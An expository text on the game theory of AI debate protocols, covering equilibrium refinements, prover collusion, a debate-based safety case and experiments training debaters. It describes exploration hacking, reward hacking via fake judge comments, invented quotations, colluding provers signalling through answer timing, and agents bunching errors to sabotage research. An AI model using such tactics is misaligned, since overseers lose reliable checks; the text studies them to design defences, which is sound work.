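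*Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2001) describes the reasoning in terms of beliefs. A player *strongly believes* something if they are certain of it from the start until the evidence rules it out. If Bob strongly believes that Alice is rational, he looks for a plan that would make her surprising move sensible, and he concludes that she is irrational only if there isn't one.

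They discuss a game of Reny's in which backward and forward induction recommend opposite replies. With its payoffs, we can turn it into a debate about a false claim:

| Course of the debate | Alice gets | Bob gets | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gives the expected answer | 3 | 0 | accepts a true answer |
| Alice makes the false claim, Bob objects at once | 1 | 2 | rejects the claim |
| Bob waits, Alice weakens the claim | 2 | 1 | accepts a weaker falsehood |
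| Bob waits, Alice presses the claim, Bob refutes it | 0 | 3 | rejects the claim |
| Bob waits, Alice presses the claim, Bob concedes | 4 | 0 | accepts the claim |

By backward induction, Bob objects at once. If he waited and Alice pressed her claim, he would refute it and she would get 0, so she would weaken it and get 2. Bob would then get 1, less than the 2 he gets by objecting immediately.

By forward induction, Alice can't be planning to weaken the claim, because that would earn her at most 2 and she has just turned down 3. The only plan that could earn her more is to press the claim and hope that Bob concedes. So Bob waits, expecting to refute her and get 3.

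If q is the probability that Alice will press the claim, waiting earns Bob 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q on average. He should wait if q is above ½ and object otherwise. If he waits and Alice's claim was only a slip, she weakens it and the verifier accepts a falsehood.

Forward induction lets Bob keep believing that Alice is rational, but he then has to suppose that she thinks he is irrational. Pressing the claim makes sense for her only if she expects him to concede when he could earn 3 by refuting her. Battigalli and Siniscalchi aim to state the assumptions behind forward induction clearly enough for others to judge whether they suit a particular case, and don't argue that any version of it is the right one.

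Normal play wouldn't reveal which kind of reasoning the provers use. Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that, in games with public moves and no ties, their strongest form of forward induction leads to the same outcome as backward induction. In this debate, Alice gives the expected answer under both, so a designer could run thousands of debates without learning how Bob would reply to the false claim.

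The designer can remove the conflict by raising Bob's payoff for an immediate objection from 2 to 3.5. Objecting is then his best reply for every q, since waiting can never give him more than 3.

### If the payments are slightly wrong

Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, examine how far an analyst can rely on a refinement when the analyst is not completely sure of the payoffs. The analyst knows who moves when and what each player sees. Chance first picks one of several versions of the game, which differ only in payoffs. The original version has probability close to 1, and the payoffs in the others stay within a fixed bound.

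Fudenberg and colleagues ask which equilibria of the original game are limits of *strict* equilibria in such nearby games as the doubts shrink to zero. In a strict equilibrium, each player would do worse by switching to any other strategy, apart from changes that can't affect anyone's payoff. A strict equilibrium passes all the standard refinements.

If a player may know less about their own payoffs than another player does, the answer is every Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. This includes equilibria that subgame perfection rejects. One is in the altered colouring game from the first section, where Alice, the first prover, falsely says "no" because Bob plans to object to every colouring.

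Now suppose that once in a million games, a bug in the payment software gives each prover 2 when Bob objects to a valid colouring. Alice can see whether the bug is present, but Bob can't. She says "no" when it is absent and sends a valid colouring when it is present. If Bob receives a valid colouring, he concludes that the bug is present and objects. His threat is now a best response, so Alice does best by saying "no" in the other 999,999 games. The verdict in those games is false, and it would still be false if the bug were rarer.

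This example requires Alice to know more about Bob's payments than he does. Fudenberg and colleagues also consider players whose private information concerns only their own payoffs and is independent of what the others know. Fewer equilibria survive this kind of uncertainty, roughly those that are trembling-hand perfect when each player's mistakes at different moves can be correlated. Some of these are still not subgame-perfect.

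Bob's problem at the end of the section on strong sequential equilibrium has this structure. He should challenge a false claim only if the probability that Alice will contest the challenge is below ¼. Suppose Alice gets 2 for honesty and 1 for an unchallenged false claim, so she is normally honest. A few Alices, however, enjoy contesting challenges and make false claims to provoke them. Bob should then challenge only if false claims made by mistake are more than three times as common as those from contentious Alices. His decision stays the same if both kinds become 1,000 times rarer.

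The safest equilibrium claims are therefore those that need no refinement, because limits of equilibria in nearby games are always Nash equilibria of the original game. If every Nash equilibrium gives the right verdict, small doubts about payoffs can spoil only a small share of verdicts. The two-module game has this property because Alice does best with her true claim whatever Bob plans, although Bob may still challenge the wrong module after a surprise. *A structure theorem for rationalizability with application to robust predictions of refinements* (2007) casts further doubt on refinements by showing that their only robust predictions are those that hold for all *rationalizable* strategies, meaning those a player could justify by some belief about rational opponents. These predictions can be made without the refinement.

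Fudenberg and colleagues keep the game fixed while the doubts shrink. They contrast this with earlier work on reputation, which kept a small doubt fixed and repeated the game more and more times. With enough repetitions, even outcomes that are not Nash equilibria of the original game can become equilibria. This is a concern when a verifier uses the same provers thousands of times.

### How large an outside interest can the payments outweigh?

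A utility gap, which measures how much some prover loses from a wrong verdict, protects against small errors in the payoffs. Suppose a prover values each outcome at up to δ more or less than its payment. The difference between two outcomes then changes by at most 2δ, so a loss of L still deters the prover if δ is below L/2. In the NEXP protocol, the smallest loss is ½, so the protocol tolerates errors below ¼ as long as the other prover follows the equilibrium.

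The protection disappears when the outside interest is larger than the loss. If the payments are in dollars, a false "yes" costs Alice at least 5/6 of a dollar, or about 83 cents, so she is still honest if she values a "yes" verdict at 80 cents. If she values it at $1,000, the verifier has to multiply all payments by more than 1,200 to be sure of deterring her. In the protocol with 100 sub-questions, one lie costs her an average of one cent, so an outside interest of two cents is enough to make her lie.

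Larger payments don't help against a prover that isn't trying to maximize its average payment. Suppose Alice cares only about her chance of getting the top payment of 1. An honest "no" always pays ½, while a false "yes" might pay 1 one time in three. She therefore lies, no matter how much the verifier multiplies the payments.

The two-prover test inside the protocol doesn't have this weakness, because its false acceptance probability is at most 1/3 whatever the provers' goals are. If the verifier answers "no" after a failed test, as suggested earlier, and requires five passes in a row with fresh questions, it will accept a false "yes" with probability at most (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%, though a false "no" still goes untested.

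### When both provers gain from the same lie

Nash equilibrium and all of its refinements so far test what one player can gain by deviating alone. Two provers that lie together can pass this test. Suppose Alice and Bob privately report whether a program is safe, and the verifier accepts it if both say "safe". Each gets 1 if their reports match and 0 otherwise, and each also gains 1 from outside the protocol if the verifier accepts an unsafe program. When the program is unsafe, their payoffs are:

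| | Bob says "unsafe" | Bob says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice says "unsafe" | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Alice says "safe" | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Telling the truth and lying are both strict equilibria, so no standard refinement, including trembling-hand perfection, rules out lying. The dominance condition of Chen and colleagues would select lying, because it gives both provers a higher payoff.

Two reports of "safe" are also what the verifier expects for a safe program. No information set is off-path, so a rule for handling surprises never applies. The earlier estimate of about million-to-one odds that matching reports are right assumed independent errors. If the pair agrees to call an unsafe program safe one time in 1,000, and safe and unsafe programs are equally common, the odds after two reports of "safe" fall to about 1,000 to one. Adding a third prover doesn't improve the odds if it tells the same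 lie.

Provers can also reach such an arrangement without outside interests if they meet repeatedly. In the original colouring game, an honest "no" pays Alice $1 and Bob nothing. If Alice sends a false colouring and Bob agrees with it, she gets $2 and he gets $1. In a single game, Bob would rather object and get $2. But suppose a series of networks has no valid colourings, and after each game another follows with probability d. If Bob ever objects, Alice says "no" from then on. Agreeing every time earns him

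1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d),

which is at least 2 if d is at least ½. The lie is then part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game, and no prover has to send the other a message.

A small change in the payments prevents this. If the verifier also pays Bob $1 when Alice says "no", objecting gets him $2 immediately and at least $1 in every later game, so he objects. The provers would still profit from an enforceable side agreement, because together they get $3 from the lie and only $2 from the truth.

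Larger protocols give a team more to gain, and we can put numbers on this in the protocol with 100 sub-questions. Suppose the right answer to every sub-question is "no". Alice gets 1, and Bob and Carol get ½ each on the one that the verifier picks, for a total of 2. Now suppose that a lie about the first sub-question would change the other 99 into ones whose right answer is "yes", for which Bob and Carol get 1 each. Alice lies about the first and tells the truth about the rest. If Bob and Carol answer truthfully, the team gets an average of

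0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 2.98.

Alice loses a cent and the others gain 99 cents between them, so a small side payment from them to her makes everyone better off. The verifier catches the lie only if it picks the first sub-question.

### A surprise can coordinate the provers

Forward induction gives provers another way to coordinate without talking. Battigalli and Siniscalchi analyse a standard game that we can adapt to questioning. Alice can accept or decline a test. If she declines, she and Bob get 2 each. If she accepts, the verifier privately asks each of them for an answer. They get nothing if their answers differ. If both tell the truth, Alice gets 1 and Bob 3, and if both tell the same lie, Alice gets 3 and Bob 1.

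In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, both would tell the truth in the test, so Alice declines it. If she accepts, Bob concludes that she will lie, because a rational Alice wouldn't give up 2 to get 1. He lies too, because he gets 1 by matching her and 0 otherwise. Although the verifier keeps them apart, Bob can infer Alice's plan from the fact that he received a question.

This inference works only if Bob thinks a rational Alice might accept the test. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that if he is certain a rational Alice would never accept it, he can conclude from her acceptance only that she is irrational, and he may still tell the truth.

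A surprise can also make a third prover suspect the other two of coordinating. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that players may have links in their past, such as having gone to the same school, so that learning about one also tells you something about the other. Copies of one model are linked much more closely than former schoolmates. In one of Fudenberg and colleagues' games, player 3 can guarantee an average payoff of at least 0 by randomizing, as long as the other two act independently. After an unexpected move, player 3 may come to think that they are coordinating, expect −0.5 from either of its active choices, and opt out. In a protocol, the last available critic could likewise decline to challenge.

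### Keeping the provers apart

Multi-prover interactive proofs, such as the private colouring test, are sound even against provers that plan false answers together, as long as they can't communicate during questioning. This guarantee also covers copies of one model, which may share a strategy without having communicated.

A very small leak can break the guarantee. The four-point network from the section on strong sequential equilibrium, for example, has six edges and no valid colouring. Alice and Bob agree in advance to colour points 1 and 2 red, point 3 blue and point 4 green, so only the edge between points 1 and 2 has ends of the same colour. If the verifier asks Alice about that edge, she calls point 1 red and point 2 green. The verifier then asks Bob about one of the two ends, and catches them if he calls point 2 red. This happens once in 12 rounds on average.

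Now suppose Alice can send Bob one bit that tells him whether she got the bad edge. If she did, he calls point 2 green, and otherwise he follows the plan. They now pass every round. If the verifier sends Bob's question only after Alice has answered, she doesn't need a message channel, because she can signal the bad edge by answering slowly. The verifier can prevent this timing signal by sending both questions at the same time.

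More rounds help only if the leak is intermittent. If the provers can communicate in half of the rounds, chosen at random, the verifier catches them once in 24 rounds instead of once in 12, so it needs about twice as many rounds. But if a channel stays open throughout one session in 100, the provers can get a false claim accepted in every such session, and adding rounds won't bring the overall error below 1%.

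## Can anyone show that trained debaters are at the required equilibrium?

Every guarantee so far, except the all-prover certificates, assumes something about how the provers play. Real provers get their strategies from training, so an equilibrium certificate applies to a pair of trained debaters only if training has brought them to the right kind of equilibrium, or close enough to one.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show to make a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for about 12 hours in an offline data centre, doing what would take people a week or two, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.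 The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. To prevent this, the developers train it through debate, probably prover-estimator debate, in which Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true.

The argument rests on four claims:

| Claim | Proposed evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game | A proof that efficient debaters could play one, signs that further training gains little, and guarantees that the debaters have explored their options | A method for getting the exploration guarantees |
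| In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases | A proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument, and trials of human judges | Evidence that small errors don't change the answers, and a way to find unknown human biases |
| The error rate stays low in deployment | Continued debate training during deployment | Guarantees for settings where a few errors could do great harm |
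| At that error rate, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm | Threat modelling, and a calculation of how many bad actions to expect | Protection against copies that coordinate despite the resets |

Buhl and colleagues don't think that anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques.

### When training levels off

The equilibrium in the first claim is between *policies*, where a policy is a model's whole way of responding across all questions and debates. Rewards that have stopped rising are evidence only of a *local* equilibrium, in which no small change to either network would increase that network's reward. Suppose Bob could expose some false results by rerunning Alice's experiments, but would first have to learn both how to find her code and how to run it. If neither skill wins debates without the other, small changes may never lead him to learn both.

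Buhl and colleagues worry most about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Bob might know a good reply to some class of false claims but never use it, so reinforcement learning would never reward and strengthen it. The debaters' rewards would level off just as they would at a real equilibrium.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to underperform selectively. The models then resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related ones. The researchers trained this behaviour in, so the result shows that it is possible but not that it is common.

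Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to rule out that a debater is holding back. One is to train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would earn. Another is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, they would count that as evidence that she wasn't holding back. But in their plan the same model learns both roles. If it hides a good reply when it plays Bob, further training may not bring it out, and Alice's reward will stay high anyway. Using a different model as Bob would make this test more convincing.

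Training continues in deployment because the agent may meet new kinds of questions, or may have behaved well only while it was in training. Every k steps, the developers retrain it on debates about its latest answers and actions. Buhl and colleagues give the total loss over T steps, leaving out constant factors, as

ρk√T + ρε′T,

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost and ε′ is the error rate at equilibrium. Retraining keeps the first term growing slowly, but the second term grows in proportion to T because the debates don't correct those errors. With k = 10 and ε′ = 0.001, the second term overtakes the first after 100 million steps.

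As an extra check, a version of the model trained for this purpose debates the finished paper n times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper has a 10% chance of passing each debate and the results are independent, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing five in a row. But if it passes because of a mistaken belief built into the simulated judge, it may pass all five.

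### What an approximate equilibrium allows in rare situations

Training can at best get close to an equilibrium. Suppose that neither debater could raise its average payoff by more than α. Bob meets some situation with probability p, and his reply there earns him L less than the best reply would. Changing that one reply would raise his average payoff by pL. The approximate equilibrium therefore requires only that pL ≤ α, or

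L ≤ α/p.

Let payoffs run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and let α be 0.001:

| How often the situation arises | Largest loss the equilibrium allows there |
|---|---|
| every second debate | 0.002 |
| 1 debate in 100 | 0.1 |
| 1 debate in 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 debate in 2,000, or less often | 2 |

Losing a debate instead of winning it lowers a debater's payoff by 2. The pair therefore still counts as being in approximate equilibrium even if Bob gives up a certain win in situations that arise at most once in 2,000 debates.

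Alice sometimes controls how rare a situation is. Suppose Bob always concedes to a lie that Alice could use on any question, but she has used it only once in 10,000 debates. Conceding lowers Bob's average payoff by at most 0.0002, which is too little to matter. But if the lie wins debates that Alice would otherwise lose, she could win them by using it every time, so the pair is far from equilibrium. Alice may well learn to do so with further training.

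However, Alice can't make a rare question more common. Suppose one question in 5,000 concerns a certain encryption library, and Bob concedes every false claim about it. Alice would gain at most 2 × 0.0002 = 0.0004 on average by lying whenever the library comes up. If the debaters play perfectly otherwise, they are at an approximate equilibrium, even though Bob would concede any false claim about the library.

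The bound on the agent's error rate has the same weakness. If at most 1% of all verdicts are wrong, up to 20% could be wrong among the 5% of debates that contain some unusual claim. Among the 1% of debates with a still rarer claim, every verdict could be wrong. The 1% bound therefore applies to a verdict picked at random, but not to one from a debate known to contain a claim that debaters almost never make.

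Buhl and colleagues allow for this by restricting their argument to settings where one error can't do much harm. They assume that every error has the worst possible effect and ask how many the agent would need for serious sabotage. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If errors are independent, ten or more occur in about one run in 9 million. But the same average would also allow the agent to make ten errors in one run out of ten and none in the others, unless retraining interrupts the errors. An agent that wants to sabotage research would have a reason to bunch its errors this way.

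Checking a smaller α takes many more debates. Limiting Bob's loss to 0.1 in a situation that arises once in a million debates would require an α of 10⁻⁷. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so measuring payoffs that precisely would take on the order of 10¹⁴ debates.

### Can a computer check the equilibrium directly?

Sampling is unnecessary for a small game, because a computer can work through the full game tree. As the section on strong sequential equilibrium explained, a computer can check that condition quickly, but checking whether given strategies satisfy the older refinements is NP-hard with three or more players. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen also proved that checking the older refinements is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number. Nobody has shown that the square-root problem is in NP, so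 even a prover who knew the answer might have no short proof of it. Miltersen considers one possible proof, an ordered list of beliefs to fall back on after each surprise, but doesn't know whether a list of manageable length always exists.

Finding a refined equilibrium is mostly no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, according to the survey of earlier results in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025). For two-player games that are not zero-sum, the task is PPAD-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known.

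With three or more players, the meaning of "approximate equilibrium" matters. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) distinguishes strategies that are close to a true refined equilibrium from strategies that almost satisfy its conditions. Finding the second kind is PPAD-complete, while finding the first belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe is harder. Rewards that have levelled off are at best evidence that the debaters' strategies almost satisfy the conditions, and those strategies may still be far from any true equilibrium.

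Polynomial-time methods exist for a zero-sum debate between two systems, but the size of the tree is again the main obstacle. *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games* (Farina, Gatti and Sandholm, 2018) computes refined equilibria of two-player zero-sum games by giving every move a minimum probability ε and then letting ε shrink. Earlier theory recommended values of ε too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. The paper's algorithm instead keeps halving ε and tests each time whether the form of the solution would stay optimal as ε shrinks to zero. It solves card games with tens of thousands of positions in a few minutes, including some up to 10,000 times larger than earlier methods could handle, but a debate of only 14 yes-or-no messages already has 32,767 positions.

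Methods that look only for a Nash equilibrium scale much further, but they don't determine how to reply to unexpected moves. Farina and colleagues give the example of Libratus, a program that beat top professionals at a two-player form of poker. Its designers approximated a Nash equilibrium and used no refinement to take advantage of opponents' mistakes. This was good enough for poker, where an equilibrium strategy secures the value of the game even if it wins less than it could after an opponent's blunder. In debate, though, if Bob fails to take advantage of a false claim, the judge may accept it.

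*Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2006) shows how to modify the standard calculation for two-player zero-sum games to produce a sequential equilibrium. Training has no equivalent step. It never rewards or penalizes Bob's reply to a message he has never seen, so that reply depends on how his network generalizes from other debates.

Buhl and colleagues offer one piece of computational evidence, which they call weak, for their first claim. A computer can find the equilibria of *tabular* Stackelberg games in polynomial time. A game is tabular if every strategy and payoff is written out, and they note that debate is not. *Trembling-Hand Perfection in Extensive-Form Games with Commitment* shows that in games with several moves, it is NP-hard to decide whether some Stackelberg equilibrium gives the leader at least a stated payoff. That result covers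 such games in general and might not apply to debate, but it shows that the tabular case is a poor guide.

### Learning an equilibrium by playing

Players may be able to approach an equilibrium without anyone writing out the game. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies players who repeat a game T times and adjust their strategies as they go. A player's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by always choosing the single action that turned out best overall. In a zero-sum game, if each player's average regret per round is at most δ, then their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than 2δ by changing strategy alone.

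With N possible messages, a known method keeps the average regret to about

√(ln N / T),

up to a constant factor. Because N enters only through its logarithm, huge numbers of messages are manageable. For messages of 1,000 binary digits, N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and ln N is about 693, so reaching an average regret of 0.001 takes around 700 million rounds.

The method assumes that each player has an *oracle* that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far, with some random noise added to the payoffs. Without the noise, an opponent could predict the replies and exploit them, and an efficient method's regret could grow with the square root of N. In a debate, the oracle would have to find the best argument among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. A language model might come close on some questions, but a developer would need to show that it does. A model that deliberately avoids good arguments would also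 fail as an oracle.

The guarantee also covers the average of all the strategies played, not the last one. In rock-paper-scissors, two learners can keep cycling from rock to paper to scissors while the average frequency of each move settles at one third. In debate, the corresponding guarantee would apply to a debater picked at random from all the versions in training, but a developer would normally deploy the latest version.

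Outside zero-sum games, simple learning can stay far from equilibrium. In *fictitious play*, each player plays a best reply to the average of the opponent's past moves. *On the Approximation Performance of Fictitious Play in Finite Games* (Goldberg, Savani and colleagues, 2011) constructs two-player games with payoffs from 0 to 1 in which both players' payoffs can forever stay almost ½ below what their best replies would give them.

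Xinyi Chen and colleagues also ran a small debate experiment without training any weights. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 reading-comprehension questions, and only the debaters could see the passage. When they added noise to the reported rewards and to the debaters' choice of words, the judge picked the right answer more often (p = 0.045 in a one-tailed test). This variant did best of the three, so the evidence is weak. The experiment also couldn't show whether training reaches an equilibrium.

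### Experiments that train debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. Both roles started from the same Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and then had separate weights. They debated multiple-choice questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension data set. At the end of each debate, stronger models such as GPT-5-mini judged the last subclaim by majority vote.

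In each of up to 100 iterations, the models played three debates per question, and Guan and Hou then trained Bob to move his estimates closer to the stronger models' verdicts. Every fifth iteration, they also updated Alice by reinforcement learning, rewarding her for finding subclaims where Bob's estimate was wrong and for breaking claims down in ways that led to correct final answers. They don't report how many times they repeated each run.

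Guan and Hou's abstract describes agents that converge to "degenerate strategies", either exploiting Bob's weaknesses or settling into uninformative play. The results in the body of the paper look more like a failure to learn. Alice's policy hardly moved from its starting point, and Guan and Hou think a frozen Alice would have behaved much the same. She would have had only about 20 updates over 100 iterations. Bob's accuracy stayed around 0.6, with no clear upward trend. In the sample debate, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob gave every subclaim a probability near ½. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one trained for four days.

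The set-up also differed from the theory in important ways. Guan and Hou treat Bob as a trusted party and train him on verdicts about the subclaims, but in the theory he is a competitor who may be dishonest. They used shallow debates and didn't test hidden flaws, which are the reason for using this protocol. They call the failures structural rather than a matter of scale, yet they list model size and computing power among the likely causes. The experiment shows that small models don't easily learn this game, but it gives little evidence about what capable debaters would do once they had learned it.

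In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind got better results with more capable models and a simpler protocol. Alice solves a competition-style mathematics problem, Bob criticizes her solution, and a judge decides whether her final answer is right. One model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned both roles. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and voted eight times on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the share against her.

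Kenton and colleagues also trained Alice alone to please the same judge. Her rewards rose, but her accuracy eventually fell. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or from Bob, and by 60% of the way through training she did this in almost every answer. When she trained with Bob, she didn't learn to do this, and the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with Bob, compared with 72.6% when she trained alone and 77.3% when they rewarded her directly for correct answers.

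Kenton and colleagues tested whether the debaters had stopped improving by playing each version of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training, and did the same for Bob. After about 40% of training, newer versions no longer did consistently better, and there was no clear cycling. This is a better test than checking for a stable win rate, because the win rate can be stable while both sides are still changing. But it compares each debater only with opponents that training produced, so if no version of Bob ever tried a certain objection, the test can't show whether Alice could answer it.

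Another experiment suggests that Bob had abilities he wasn't using. His reward levelled off early, but he learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect when the researchers trained him with the right answers, and he did it well. He made only slow progress when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. The judge's stubbornness or noisy votes may therefore have held him back.

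The positive result also depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. Without a limit, Bob exploited the judge's preference for long answers and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and protocols, debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them. Even with a limit, Bob often invented quotations and bluffed about errors when the judge was weaker. Alice's accuracy still improved for a while. Debate can therefore be useful for training even when the judge should not trust the arguments in a particular transcript.

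Kenton and colleagues compare their findings with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. Alice's accuracy also rose in that work, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) study debate using existing models, without training them. Kenton and colleagues report that debate helped in that study only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

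Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing unexpected claims when they instructed Alice to give wrong answers and then trained her as usual. She learned to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at a similar level to before. This shows that the rewards can overcome a prompt, but not what a fully trained Bob would do if a fully trained Alice suddenly made a false claim.

### Testing the replies to surprises

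A more direct test would plant false claims in debates between trained systems. Testers could choose questions with known answers, replace one of Alice's messages with a falsehood, and let Bob and the judge continue. If the judge accepts none of 300 planted claims, the testers can be 95% confident that it would accept fewer than 1% of claims drawn in the same way. Waiting for Alice to make 300 such claims herself would take about 3 million debates if she made one in every 10,000.

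Alice's later behavior depends on how the testers create the surprise. If they change one message and then return control to her, she may withdraw the false claim at the next turn. Her error then resembles the isolated mistakes in Selten's theory. If they instead alter a file that she reads, she may defend the claim consistently, as a prover with a real misunderstanding would. Bob might handle one case well and the other badly, so a thorough test would include both.

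When the verifier questions the provers privately, how often the designers plant each false claim during training also determines what Bob believes. In the two-module game, if they plant errors in module 1 nine times as often as in module 2, Bob learns to challenge module 1 every time. He then catches 90% of the planted errors but none of those in module 2. A test that reports only his average would hide this failure. More training can't fix it, because Bob would need to know which claim Alice made.

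Testers can also look for weaknesses they haven't thought of by freezing Bob and training a new Alice to beat him. Any gain she finds is a lower limit on how far the original pair is from equilibrium. Finding no gain doesn't show that the pair is at equilibrium, since a stronger attacker might succeed. To find weaknesses on rare questions, the testers have to train the attacker on those questions alone. An attacker who exploits Bob's blind spot about the encryption library gains at most 0.0004 on average over all questions, which is easy to miss, but up to 2 on questions about the library.

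The attacker should be rewarded for getting a false answer accepted, not for winning the debate. In the earlier game where an unchallenged answer counts as a draw, an attacker that tries to raise Alice's payoff against a silent Bob will fail, but one that looks for false verdicts will find one immediately.

All of these tests require questions whose answers the testers already know. In subjects like mathematics, testers can compare the verdict with the right answer, but Buhl and colleagues warn that judges who do well there may do worse on questions whose answers nobody can check. Kenton and colleagues also expect that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when a question has no objective answer.
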